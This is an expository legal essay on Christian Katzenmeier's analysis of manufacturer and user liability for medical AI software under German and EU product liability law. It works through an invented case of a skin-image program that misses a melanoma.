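# Christian Katzenmeier on product and manufacturer liability for medical AI software

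## Katzenmeier's question and the two routes to a manufacturer under German law

Medical AI software uses machine learning to help diagnose or treat patients, for instance by reading X-rays or estimating how likely a tumour is. If it contributes to an injury, the patient can seek compensation from the doctor or hospital that used it (the user) or the company that made it (the manufacturer). Christian Katzenmeier, a German scholar of medical and liability law at the University of Cologne, has asked when the manufacturer must pay under existing German law, and how legislators and courts should change that law. On 9 December 2026, a new German Product Liability Act replaces much of the statute he analysed.

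In 2002, Katzenmeier wrote his habilitation, the thesis that qualifies a German academic for a chair, on doctors' liability. He signed *Rainer Hess und das Institut für Medizinrecht der Universität zu Köln* (Katzenmeier, 2012) as managing director of Cologne's Institute for Medical Law. Universität Göttingen's profile *Prof. Dr. iur. Christian Katzenmeier*, which is undated but mentions a prize he won in 2022, also names him as head of the institute and as an editor of the journal *Medizinrecht* (MedR). He also gave the Bundestag's health committee an expert statement on a hardship fund for victims of treatment errors (Katzenmeier, 2020).

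He first set out his view of medical AI in that journal. A 2019 article (MedR 2019, p. 259) covered big data, health apps, AI and robotics in medicine, and a 2021 article (MedR 2021, p. 859) dealt with liability for AI. In 2024 he published a shortened and updated version of the second article as an open-access book chapter, *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens* ("The liability framework for the digitalisation of health care"). The chapter discusses the European Commission's 2022 proposal for a new product liability directive, not the text that the EU adopted in October 2024, so his praise or criticism of the proposal may not apply to the final version. He has also written commentaries on the Product Liability Act of 1989, one of them with Tobias Voigt.

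### An illustration

In an invented case, a hospital buys a program that rates photographs of skin lesions for the risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The program passed its tests before the sale and keeps learning from new images, which it receives through a record system made by another company. Some months later, a dermatologist photographs a patient's mole. The program rates the mole as harmless, and the dermatologist accepts the rating and sends the patient home. A year later, another doctor finds a melanoma that has spread. The hospital maintained the program properly, and the dermatologist followed the instructions for use.

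### Why the user is usually not liable

A patient in this position will normally turn to the hospital first. Under sections 630a and 280(1) of the German Civil Code (BGB), the hospital owes her damages if it breached a duty under their treatment contract. According to Katzenmeier, doctors and hospitals must use equipment that matches the current state of medical knowledge, have specialists service it, train themselves in its use, follow the operating instructions exactly and keep checking that it works. He adds that the unpredictability of AI makes these duties considerably more demanding, but they remain duties of care. A hospital does not guarantee that its devices will work without error, and using an autonomous system that meets the requirements is not in itself a breach. If such a system is safer than a human, the hospital may even have to justify not using it.

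So the claim against the hospital fails if everyone there took proper care. It would succeed if the mole looked suspicious enough that a competent dermatologist should have overruled the program, but then the patient wins because of the doctor's own mistake.

Katzenmeier reviews several ways German lawyers have tried to avoid this result. One is section 630h(1) BGB, which presumes an error when a risk materialises that the hospital could fully control. He thinks the presumption does not fit, because the hospital can control whether it uses the system but not what the system decides in the particular case. Oliver Brand, whom he cites, disagrees. Another is to treat the program as a "digital assistant" and attribute its failure to the hospital, as section 278 BGB does with the fault of human staff. Gunther Teubner has argued for this, saying that someone who replaces employees with machines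 should not be better off than someone who keeps the employees. Katzenmeier replies that section 278 attributes fault, and a program cannot be at fault.

Katzenmeier is more receptive to section 831 BGB, the tort rule for people who appoint others to carry out a task. It requires only that the assistant acted unlawfully, not culpably, and he accepts that an autonomous system can meet that condition. But the principal escapes liability by showing that he selected and supervised the assistant with care, which a hospital that cannot influence the program's decisions can usually do. Katzenmeier rejects treating the user like the keeper of an animal, because German law allows liability without wrongdoing only where the legislature has provided for it.

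Herbert Zech takes the opposite view and would hold the user liable because the system is autonomous. Katzenmeier objects that this conflicts with the fault principle of current law, because a doctor who could not have recognised the system's error has not been careless. Although he is interested in the manufacturer's liability, he does not argue that doctors should be spared. For the future, he would abolish the defence in section 831, which would make hospitals liable for their programs' failures much more often.

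While AI still counts as a new method, the doctor has to tell the patient so and mention that it may carry unknown risks. Katzenmeier relies here on a Federal Court of Justice judgment about Robodoc, a computer-guided surgical robot in use until 2004. A patient who never received this information may have a claim against the doctor even if the treatment was careful, whatever the quality of the software.

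### Why the manufacturer, and on what legal basis

The main argument for making the manufacturer pay is control. If anyone determines how the program behaves, it is the manufacturer, who can continue to influence digital products after the sale through updates. Katzenmeier takes the principle that liability follows control from the liability scholar Gerhard Wagner. Katzenmeier also reports arguments for holding the user liable. The user decides when, where and how to employ the system, takes the immediate benefit, and is much easier for a patient to find than the maker of whichever component went wrong. The 73rd German Jurists' Conference in 2022 favoured a model close to the one for road accidents, where the keeper of the car pays first and the insurer then seeks recourse from the manufacturer. Katzenmeier notes that this detour costs more to administer. He does not settle on a formula for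 dividing the burden and says only that control, benefit and attributability all have to count.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 and the German act that accompanies it govern how manufacturers test and sell medical AI software, but according to Katzenmeier, neither contains special liability rules. A patient therefore has to rely on general law, which offers two routes: the Product Liability Act of 1989 (Produkthaftungsgesetz, the "old Product Liability Act") and fault-based producer liability under section 823(1) BGB, the general tort provision.

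| | Old Product Liability Act | Section 823(1) BGB |
|---|---|---|
| Ground of liability | A defective product injured someone | The manufacturer breached a duty of care and injured someone |
| Fault | Not necessary | Necessary, but courts presume it |
| Decisive time | Placing on the market | Before and after the sale |
| Who could make the rule stricter | The EU legislature | German courts or the German parliament |

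Under the old Act, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people may legitimately expect. The patient does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. However, the Act covers only products, and German lawyers dispute whether software without a physical carrier is a product in the legal sense. The defect must also have existed when the manufacturer placed the product on the market, that is, first supplied it. For the skin-image program, this means the version the manufacturer supplied, before it had learned from the hospital's images.

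Under section 823(1), by contrast, anyone who creates a source of danger has to take reasonable precautions so that it does not harm others. A manufacturer's duty continues after the sale and includes monitoring the product in use and, where necessary, warning customers or recalling it. What the manufacturer did in the months between the sale and the missed melanoma therefore matters under this section. But a manufacturer that did everything it reasonably could is not liable, even if the program was dangerous.

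The patient can rely on both routes at once, because section 15(2) of the old Act leaves claims under the general law intact. But both claims fail if the program was sound on delivery, later learned something wrong, and the manufacturer could neither foresee nor prevent it. Because of such cases, several German authors speak of a "liability gap".

### Autonomy risk and interconnection risk

Katzenmeier attributes the strain on existing law to particular features of AI systems, two of which recur throughout his analysis. The first is autonomy risk, the risk that a system makes a harmful decision that nobody specifically programmed or foresaw. By autonomy he means a purely technical property, not the personal autonomy of a human being. An ordinary device harms people when it breaks or is badly designed, but an image classifier can run exactly as its developers intended and still label a melanoma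 as harmless, because it derived its criteria from training data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. In a passage Katzenmeier quotes, Teubner likewise locates the danger in the wrong decision rather than in a computer malfunction.

Interconnection risk is the risk that links to other systems and data sources cause harm or make its cause hard to identify. AI systems usually exchange data with other programs, often from other companies, and errors can pass between them. In the illustration, the program may have judged badly, or the record system may have compressed the photograph so heavily that the warning signs disappeared. The two look the same from the outside, so it is hard for the patient to know which company to sue. More supervision by the doctor would not necessarily help, since the doctor sees only the result.

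Katzenmeier was cautious about how much of this is already a problem in medicine. In the 2024 chapter he wrote that hardly any autonomous medical systems were causing harm directly, as self-driving cars can on the road, and that humans as a rule still carried out what the AI decided. He noted that Robodoc was not autonomous and classed the da Vinci surgical system as merely automated. His counterexample was the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, which in 2022 performed a keyhole operation without human help for the first time. His caveat describes the situation in 2024, and it also fits the skin-image case, in which a dermatologist still stood between the program and the patient. A manufacturer would certainly point to that dermatologist in its defence.

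### How EU law binds German law

Germany passed the old Act to implement Directive 85/374/EEC (the "1985 Directive"), the first EU law on liability for defective products. A directive requires member states to bring their own law into line with it by a deadline. An injured patient sues the manufacturer under the national act, and the courts interpret that act in light of the directive.

The 1985 Directive also aims at full harmonisation, so within its scope a member state may be neither stricter nor milder than the directive. The Court of Justice of the EU read it this way in 2002. This seriously constrains Katzenmeier's reform ideas. The German legislature could not drop the defect requirement from the Act on its own, nor could it make the manufacturer prove that its product was sound, because the directive places that burden on the injured person. Either change needs a decision at European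 level. Section 823(1) is more flexible, and Katzenmeier thinks German courts could shift the burden of proof there on their own.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the "2024 Directive"), which replaces the 1985 Directive, keeps this approach. The German insurers' association (GDV) commented on a German draft of December 2025 in its *Stellungnahme des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft*. It points to full harmonisation under Article 3 and finds that the draft adds nothing beyond the 2024 Directive. The German legislature had little room to adopt or reject Katzenmeier's proposals for the statutory route, because the EU had already made most of the choices.

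### The timetable, and which law applies to which product

The Commission presented its proposal on 28 September 2022. The adopted Directive is dated 23 October 2024 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 18 November. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) by the medical technology association BVMed. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to implement it.

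Germany used nearly all of that time. The federal government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reached parliament in February 2026 and replaces the 1989 Act entirely. Wagner (2026), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, told the Bundestag's legal affairs committee in April that the new act would supersede the old one just as the new Directive supersedes its predecessor. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reported before the vote that the committee had since made its own recommendation, so the Act's wording may differ from the February bill's. The Bundestag passed the Act on 8 October 2026. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a software practitioner's blog post and not an official record, reports that it was published in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October.

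The new rules do not apply to older products. The Directive originally covered products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026", which would have excluded the ninth. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), a correction of 7 May 2026, changed the date to 8 December. PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026) likewise says the German bill covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

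Which Product Liability Act applies depends on when the manufacturer first supplied the product, not when the injury occurred. If the manufacturer supplied the skin-image program in June 2026 and it missed the melanoma in the spring of 2027, the old Act still governs the statutory claim. If the manufacturer had first supplied it in January 2027, the new Act would apply. In both cases, the patient can also bring a claim under section 823(1) BGB.

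## Whether medical AI software is a product, and when it is defective

A claim under either Product Liability Act requires a product and a defect. Under the new Act, the skin-image program is clearly a product. But the old Act will continue for years to govern programs supplied before 9 December 2026, so the dispute over whether software without a physical carrier is a product still matters.

### Downloaded software under the old Act

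Section 2 of the old Act defines a product as any movable thing. For a long time, most German authors decided whether software was a product by looking at the medium it came on. Wagner (2025) explains in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0* that they considered code intangible, but a CD or USB stick is a movable thing and brings the data stored on it within the law. A hospital that downloads its program receives no such object, so Jürgen Oechsler, in the Staudinger commentary on the BGB, denies that downloaded software is a product. Katzenmeier thinks it is, as do Gerald Spindler, Wagner, Philipp Hacker and Tobias Voigt. Spindler and Wagner argue from the law's protective purpose, since a dangerous program threatens patients equally however it reached the hospital.

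The statutory wording supports Oechsler's view. The BGB defines a thing as a physical object, and the 1985 Directive mentions only one intangible product, electricity, which suggests that it excludes all others. But Wagner notes that one can also treat electricity as an example and extend the rule to similar goods by analogy. The BGB's definition is not decisive either, because courts must interpret the Act in light of the 1985 Directive. Oechsler's view also leads to the odd result that the same code is a product on a USB stick but not as a download.

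The argument from purpose also has a weakness. Any limit on liability leaves some injured people without a claim, so the wish to protect them cannot show where the legislature drew the limit. In Krone (C-65/20, 2021), a newspaper had printed wrong health advice. Readers who follow such advice need protection as much as buyers of a faulty kettle, but the EU Court of Justice held that information is not a product, even when it is printed in a newspaper, which is itself a movable thing.

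Wagner concludes that Krone also defeats the argument about CDs and USB sticks, because storing code on a disk no more makes it a product than printing advice on paper does. Courts therefore have to ask whether the code itself is a product. On a strictly physical reading, even software on a disk would then fall outside the old Act, which goes further than most supporters of that reading wanted. But Krone does not exclude software, because a program processes data and produces results itself, whereas printed advice does nothing until somebody follows it. Katzenmeier's side seems to have the better argument, but a manufacturer sued under the old Act can still dispute that software is a product.

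Claimants and manufacturers can also both cite the reform. Katzenmeier reported that the Commission and the German government had announced a "clarification", which implies that software was already a product. A manufacturer will answer that legislators added the word "software" because the old law did not include it, and that the new rules do not apply to older products anyway.

### Software under the new law

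For newer programs, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software in the term "product", which still covers all movables (Article 4(1)). According to recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, in the German version, *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2024), software includes AI systems, whether customers store it on a device, reach it through the cloud or subscribe to it as a service. Wagner adds that a program still counts as a product if it stays on the manufacturer's servers and processes the hospital's images there. The definition also covers custom-made programs, which some authors had excluded under the 1985 Directive.

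Section 2 of the Bundesregierung's bill lists software as a product without mentioning the cloud, but the bill's introduction says that the method of supply is irrelevant. BVMed also counts cloud software as a product under the bill. Shortly before the Act took effect, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the Act covers apps, software and AI systems. The internet industry association eco complains in its Bundestag lobby register entry, *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that "software" and "AI" remain undefined. The missing definitions should rarely matter for medical AI, because an image classifier is software on any plausible definition.

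A hospital can be a manufacturer, because Article 4(10) includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A university hospital that writes its own skin-image program may therefore be liable to the patient even if the hospital was not at fault. Public funding alone does not protect the hospital, since recital 26 includes products made for publicly funded services.

The record system that delivers the photographs is also software, and therefore a product with its own manufacturer. It may also be a component of the skin-image program. Article 4 treats a connected digital service as a component if the program could not perform one of its functions without it. Under section 4 of the bill, the program's manufacturer is liable for a faulty component if it connected the component itself or agreed to someone else doing so. According to recital 18, making the connection technically possible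 does not alone count as agreement. So if the hospital linked the two systems on its own initiative, the program's manufacturer is probably not liable for the record system as a faulty component. Its own program may still be defective, because Article 7(2)(d) requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products. To be safe, the program might have to reject a heavily compressed photograph instead of rating the mole as harmless.

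### Open-source software

The 2024 Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The German bill includes this exception in its definition of a product. If a university group publishes a melanoma classifier that anyone may use and change, the group is normally not liable under the Act. A company that builds the classifier into a commercial program is liable for the whole program, including the classifier.

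Free software can be commercial. Under recital 14, it is commercial if the supplier receives personal data in return and uses them for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer who provides a free classifier in exchange for identifiable patient images, and trains its next model on them, would probably be acting commercially.

Wagner doubts that the exception is needed. People who supply software outside a commercial activity do not place it on the market in the Directive's sense, so they would not be liable under the Directive anyway. They remain subject to national tort law, which in Germany means section 823(1) BGB.

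### Is a wrong diagnosis just wrong information?

Recital 13 keeps the distinction from Krone. Information is not a product, and the liability rules do not apply to the content of e-books and media files or to mere source code, the text programmers write to create a program. Wagner points out that excluding source code changes little, because all software is based on it and a company that supplies a working program supplies a product.

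The exclusion of information from product liability could be more important. The rating "harmless" is information, and the dermatologist was as free to ignore it as a newspaper reader is to ignore health tips. The manufacturer could argue that the patient's case is the same as Krone, except that the information came from a computer. Wagner's examples give this argument some support. In his view, product liability covers neither an e-book with wrong medical advice nor a smartphone app that gives false information about edible mushrooms.

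For the skin-image program, the argument should fail. The program calculated a rating from this patient's photograph rather than reproducing a text that somebody had written. If the rating is wrong because the program works badly, the fault lies in the software. Recital 33 also names smoke detectors as products whose purpose is to prevent harm, although a smoke detector only informs people, who then have to act. That example would make no sense if a smoke detector's failure were treated as a case of mere information.

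The distinction between stored content and calculated results is harder to apply to a language model that answers a doctor's question in prose. A drug reference program contains wrong information if it displays a misprinted dose, and is faulty software if it miscalculates the dose from the patient's weight. A language model's answer reads like an article, but the program generated it for that question. Wagner expects the new rules to have far-reaching consequences for such models, but neither Article 4 nor recital 13 specifies how to treat a wrong answer.

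### What safety people may expect

Article 7(1) of the 2024 Directive keeps the old Act's test of legitimate safety expectations and adds that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Under Recital 30, the expectations of the general public count, not those of a particular person. A patient therefore cannot demand a program that never errs just because she believed hers was infallible.

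The manufacturer also cannot lower the standard with a disclaimer. Under Recital 31, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The recital's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. A manufacturer should therefore expect some busy dermatologists to accept a rating without looking closely at the mole, even if the instructions tell them to check.

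The reference to legal requirements matters for medical devices, which have to meet detailed safety rules. Wagner reads it to mean that a breach makes the product defective only if the rule concerns safety and protects interests covered by the Directive, such as health. A product that meets all the rules can still be defective, because the public may be entitled to expect more.

### Three yardsticks for an AI system

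Wagner notes that some defects are easy to define. If a product leaves the factory without the safety features its manufacturer specified, it is defective, even if nobody could have foreseen or prevented the deviation. Autonomy risk is harder, because the program may be working as specified, so the court has to decide whether the specified design was safe enough.

Katzenmeier thinks an autonomous system can hardly be compared with a careful human. One reason may be that the two make different mistakes. A program may recognise a melanoma that no dermatologist would have suspected and then miss an obvious one because a hair crosses the photograph. Katzenmeier says courts should consider measuring the system against comparable AI systems instead. He cites Wagner and an EU expert group that took a similar view in 2019.

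Katzenmeier also briefly mentions a third approach, Voigt's, which favours a more objective notion of defect that depends less on conduct and care. Voigt's *Produkthaftung* (2026), which Katzenmeier had cited as forthcoming, starts from the premise that product liability is based on human error during production. Applied to the skin-image program, Voigt's approach might mean asking how much danger the public has to accept from a melanoma test, whether a person or a program performs it.

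In the invented figures below, dermatologists and several programs each examine 1,000 melanomas, and all raise the same number of false alarms on harmless moles. This matters because a program could otherwise avoid every miss by calling all moles suspicious.

| | Missed by the program in dispute | Missed by careful dermatologists | Missed by comparable programs | Result by human yardstick | Result by system yardstick |
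|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common melanomas | 100 | 150 | 50 | Not defective | Defective |
| A rare type with few training images | 100 | 60 | 130 | Defective | Not defective |

The program does better than doctors on common melanomas, but a competing program would have been safer for patients. For the rare type, it is the best program available, but patients would have been safer without any program. A court that followed Voigt could treat both comparisons as relevant without being bound by either, but it would still have to decide how many missed melanomas are too many.

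The human standard is also ambiguous, because a court could apply it to average performance or to individual decisions. Suppose careful dermatologists would have caught 30 of the 100 common melanomas the program misses. The program then catches 80 of the 150 that the dermatologists would miss, so using it in their place prevents 50 misses overall. If courts looked at individual decisions, the manufacturer would have to compensate those 30 patients, although its program made patients safer on average. Those patients would get nothing from the manufacturer if courts looked at averages, even though a careful doctor would have found their cancer.

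The system yardstick need not make every system but the best defective. Katzenmeier speaks of comparable systems, not of the best one, so a court could use the normal range of performance. If one program misses 50 melanomas and the others miss between 60 and 100, the others would then not be defective merely because patients could have had a safer program. Article 7(3) of the 2024 Directive likewise provides that a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one exists, whether the better one was already on sale or appeared later, and section 8(3) of the bill repeats this. A better program can still count as evidence together with other facts, for instance that its manufacturer achieved the improvement with a cheap and well-known technique.

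The opposite problem seems more serious. If all manufacturers train their programs mainly on images of light skin, all the programs may perform badly on dark skin, and none looks defective next to the others. The first program of its kind has no competitors to compare it with. Comparing a program only with other programs therefore seems too weak a test, at least where the program takes over a task that doctors already perform well. Article 7 does not prevent a court from using human performance as a minimum and comparable programs as evidence of how much better the program could have been.

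Katzenmeier leaves it to the courts to set concrete standards case by case, and notes that modern technology can make this harder. Wagner's approach is closer to negligence law than Voigt's, since even under the new Directive he would ask which safety measures a reasonable manufacturer would have taken in advance. For design defects under the old Act, the Federal Court of Justice has already aligned the test with section 823(1) BGB. Recital 30 of the new Directive calls for an objective analysis of safety, which fits Voigt's approach well but does not exclude Wagner's.

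### Defects in a whole series of devices

In Boston Scientific (C-503/13), a case about implanted heart devices, the EU Court of Justice allowed courts to treat a device as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. Recital 30 of the 2024 Directive now contains such a rule, under which it is enough that the product belongs to the same production series as one with a proven defect. The stated reason is the especially high safety expectations for products such as life-sustaining medical devices.

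The rule adds little for ordinary software, because all copies of a version are identical and share any design flaw. It could help with programs that keep learning, if the version that rated the patient's mole no longer exists but a copy in another hospital has a proven defect. But it is unclear whether copies that have learned from different images still belong to one series. A court would also have to decide whether a diagnostic program resembles a life-sustaining device, since its errors can be fatal even though it does not keep patients alive. A single missed melanoma in another hospital would not prove that the copy there was defective.

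### Programs that keep learning

Article 7(2)(c) and section 7 of the bill require courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects it. According to recital 32, people are entitled to expect manufacturers to design software and its algorithms to prevent dangerous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should therefore remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

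Suppose the skin-image program missed 80 of 1,000 common melanomas on delivery and 140 after some months of learning. It is still slightly better than the dermatologists in the table, but the patient can argue that a safe program would have tested itself on a fixed set of images after each round of learning and discarded any change that made it worse. Because she is objecting to a design that allowed the program to get worse, she does not have to show that a careful human would have judged her mole differently.

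Taken literally, recital 32 would make the manufacturer liable for any harmful behaviour that the program learned, which comes close to liability without a defect. But Article 7 lists the ability to learn as only one circumstance among several, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot replace it. A program with good safeguards that misses one melanoma is therefore not automatically defective. In the patient's case, the outcome also depends heavily on whether the court judges the program as the manufacturer delivered it or as it was when it rated her mole.

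## Duties after release and the defences open to the manufacturer

A claim under the old Act depends on the version the manufacturer delivered, so anything the manufacturer did or failed to do afterwards matters only under section 823(1) BGB.

### Monitoring, warning and recall

The manufacturer's duty to monitor products after the sale is both passive and active. It has to examine the complaints it receives and look for problems itself, for instance by following the specialist literature.

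Katzenmeier considers it insufficient for manufacturers of autonomous systems to monitor only publicly accessible sources. In his view, they must also check the learning mechanisms and, where available and permitted by data protection law, the underlying data and sources. For the skin-image program, this could mean regularly testing each hospital's copy on the same photographs with confirmed diagnoses, and examining the images that copy learned from if its results get worse. Waiting for complaints would not be enough, because a missed melanoma may only come to light a year later, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the program.

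The data protection proviso could limit the duty considerably, because photographs of patients are health data and a hospital may not be allowed to send them to a company. But the manufacturer could design the program so that each copy runs the test inside the hospital and reports only its error rate.

A breach of the duty to monitor supports the patient's claim only if proper monitoring would have protected her. Suppose the program's performance fell in March and the dermatologist photographed her mole in May. Monthly tests would have revealed the problem in time for a warning. If performance had instead fallen the day before her appointment, no reasonable test would have prevented the wrong rating. Even then, a warning in June might have helped her, because the hospital could have called back patients whose moles the program had recently rated harmless.

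The manufacturer often only has to issue a warning. In a 2008 case about electrically adjustable care beds, the Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer does not generally have to repair dangerous products at its own expense if a warning protects people sufficiently. A hospital that receives a clear warning can stop using the program. A notice that accuracy "may vary" would hardly be sufficient, because a dermatologist could not tell from it which ratings to distrust.

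Courts presume fault, but Katzenmeier expects the manufacturer to rebut the presumption if the system's misbehaviour was unforeseeable and unavoidable. Stricter monitoring duties make the presumption harder to rebut, because regular tests reveal more problems.

### Honda and other companies' products

The monitoring duty also covers dangers that arise only when a product is combined with another manufacturer's. Katzenmeier cites the Federal Court of Justice's Honda judgment of 1986 (BGHZ 99, 167). A man had died on a Honda motorcycle fitted with another company's handlebar fairing, which made the motorcycle unstable at high speed. The court held that a manufacturer and its distribution company may have to watch for such dangers and counteract them, even if the accessory is not theirs.

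The manufacturer's duties depend on its connection with the accessory. It may have to test accessories that its product needs, that it recommends or that it provides fittings for. For other accessories, it usually only has to monitor the market until there are concrete signs of danger.

In software, an interface is the closest equivalent to a fitting. If the skin-image program has an interface for the hospital's record system, its manufacturer should find out how that system alters photographs. The patient may therefore be able to rely on Honda where the new Act's rules on components don't help, because those rules require more than an interface.

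Katzenmeier names Peter Ulmer as a critic of the judgment. The title of Ulmer's 1988 article asks whether a manufacturer has any duty to monitor, test and warn about other companies' products. One can object that the accessory's maker knows it best and is already liable for it, and that no manufacturer can keep track of everything customers attach to its products. A company that warns against someone else's product also risks a lawsuit if the warning is wrong.

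These objections seem weaker for medical software than for motorcycles. A motorcycle manufacturer does not see what riders bolt onto their machines, whereas an image program receives every photograph and can measure its resolution and compression. But the manufacturer may be unable to tell that another system has swapped two patients' photographs, and expecting it to detect every such error would be unreasonable.

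### Two defences under the old Act

Even if the program was defective, section 1(2) of the old Act offers the manufacturer several defences. Two of them are especially important for learning systems:

- Under no. 2, the manufacturer is not liable if the circumstances suggest that the product did not yet have the defect when the manufacturer placed it on the market (the "later-defect defence").
- Under no. 5, it is not liable if the state of science and technology at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect (the "development-risk defence").

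The focus on the time of sale and the development-risk defence are both hard to reconcile with the idea behind no-fault liability. According to Wagner, Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official responsible for the 1985 Directive, was strongly influenced by the Californian judge Roger Traynor. Traynor argued that manufacturers should pay because they can insure themselves and spread the cost over all customers through the price. That argument applies equally to defects nobody could have discovered. But Taschner did not fully prevail, and Wagner sees both elements as resembling a negligence test.

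To use the later-defect defence against the patient, the manufacturer could run her photograph through an archived copy of the version it delivered. If that copy rates the mole as suspicious, the error came from what the program later learned in the hospital, and the manufacturer can argue that the program was sound when it left the company. The manufacturer cannot blame the error on that learning if the archived copy also rates the mole as harmless.

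The patient can reply that the program was defective from the start because its design allowed it to get worse. If the court agrees, the later-defect defence fails whatever the archived copy shows. The defence is stronger if the program did not change but the hospital's record system began compressing photographs after an update. The patient would then have to argue that a safe program would have rejected such photographs from the beginning.

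The manufacturer can then turn to the development-risk defence. It might argue that, even if the design was flawed on delivery, nobody could have known at the time that learning from this hospital's images would lead the program to misjudge such a mole. The patient's best answer to the later-defect defence is that the flaw was in the program from the start, but this does not rebut the development-risk defence.

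### Is unforeseeable behaviour a development risk?

Katzenmeier reports the view that the defences exclude liability for precisely the risks that result from an autonomous system's unforeseeable behaviour. He cites Jürgen Taeger, Spindler and Oechsler for this view, but also cites its critics and does not take a side.

Teubner objects that developers deliberately program the unpredictability into the system, so they should not be able to defend themselves by saying that a bad decision was unforeseeable. Zech calls the problem a design defect. Luisa Mühlböck and Jochen Taupitz are also critical, while Yannick Frost and Marlene Kießling take a more nuanced position.

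The EU Court of Justice interpreted the defence in Commission v United Kingdom (C-300/95, 1997). The Commission thought the British statute was too generous because it referred to what a producer of similar products might be expected to discover. The Court dismissed the action because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the statute contrary to the 1985 Directive. But it made clear that the test is objective. The most advanced knowledge counts, even if nobody in the industry uses it, provided it was accessible when the manufacturer first supplied the product.

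The manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its competitors did not test for the error either. An obscure publication may still be inaccessible. The Advocate General's example in the case was research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, although online access and machine translation make it less convincing today.

C-300/95 does not settle what must have been undiscoverable for the development risk defence to apply. It could be the specific error, that this program would misjudge this mole, or the general hazard that a program of this kind may get worse as it learns. If the specific error is what counts, the defence would cover nearly every mistake of an autonomous system, because nobody can predict its individual decisions, whereas it would rarely help the manufacturer if the general hazard counts.

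German case law focuses on whether the general hazard was discoverable. In 1995, the Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence in the case of a mineral-water bottle that had exploded and injured a child, because the danger of fine cracks in such bottles was well known, even if nobody could have found the crack in that particular bottle. In the airbag judgment of 2009 (VI ZR 107/08), a driver blamed his stroke on side airbags that had gone off without a collision. The court held that what mattered was whether the general risk of failure associated with the chosen design was discoverable, not the specific defect that caused the injury.

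However, almost any hazard is known if described generally enough. Everybody knows that software makes mistakes, and if that were enough, no program could benefit from the defence. The airbag judgment is more precise because it refers to the chosen design. A company that designs a program to keep learning accepts the risk that new data will make it worse at tasks it used to do well, a problem computer scientists have described since the late 1980s. If this made the skin-image program worse at recognising common melanomas, the defence should fail.

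The development risk defence might succeed if the program failed in a way that no accessible research had described. Suppose a new type of camera leaves an invisible pattern in its photographs, and the program learns to associate the pattern with harmless moles. The manufacturer could say that nobody knew about the pattern. The patient could answer that image classifiers are known to rely on irrelevant features, so the manufacturer should have checked for them. German courts have not settled how closely the known hazard has to resemble the actual failure.

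On the case law, Teubner and Zech seem to have the better argument, but it should not be taken too far. If unpredictability alone were a design defect, every self-learning program would be defective, and the old Act would in effect impose liability without a defect. Losing the development-risk defence does not lead to such liability, because the patient still has to show that the program was defective.

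### Control through updates

Katzenmeier also criticised the old Act for tying manufacturers' duties to the time a product is placed on the market, because manufacturers can update digital products for as long as they are in use. He argued that the EU should amend the 1985 Directive, and noted that the Commission's 2022 proposal did this.

Wagner also argues that manufacturers decide how safe to make a product by weighing the cost of precautions against their benefits, and that they decide well only if they bear the full cost of the harm. Under the old Act, in Wagner's view, a manufacturer that finds a weakness in a program it has already sold has little incentive to fix it beyond avoiding claims under section 823(1).

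Spindler, whom Katzenmeier cites, doubts that the manufacturer has this much control. Component makers, programmers, suppliers of training data and the operators of the networks that deliver updates all influence an AI system. In the skin-image case, the hospital provides the images from which the program learns.

Spindler is right that the manufacturer often does not control everything, but this does not mean it should be free of liability. The manufacturer decides whether the program learns from a hospital's images, which safeguards apply and whether the program can return to an earlier version. If another company also contributed to the harm, the patient can claim the whole amount from any of those liable, who then divide it among themselves. Spindler's point is stronger if an outsider changed the program in a way the manufacturer could neither see nor stop.

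### What the new Act changes

The 2024 Directive makes control a central criterion. Under section 8 of the German government's bill, courts judge a product's safety as of the time it left the manufacturer's control, or as of the time of the injury if the manufacturer still had control then. A manufacturer has control if it supplies updates or changes the product, agrees to someone else doing so, or is merely able to supply updates. It therefore cannot give up control simply by neglecting the product. Announcing the end of support should not be enough either, as long as the manufacturer still has the technical means to deliver an update.

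For medical AI, this largely removes the later-defect defence. Section 9(2) of the bill, which implements Article 11(1)(c) and (2) of the Directive, keeps the defence in principle. But a manufacturer with control cannot use it if the defect is due to software (including updates), a connected digital service, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed for safety. Since the skin-image program is software, it no longer matters whether the archived copy would have rated the mole correctly.

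Under Recital 51 of the Directive, this does not oblige the manufacturer to provide updates. A hospital cannot sue for an update under the new Act, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary one cannot defend itself by saying that the program was safe on delivery. The recital also protects a manufacturer that supplied the update if the owner did not install it. The patient may then have a good claim against the hospital for failing to maintain its equipment properly.

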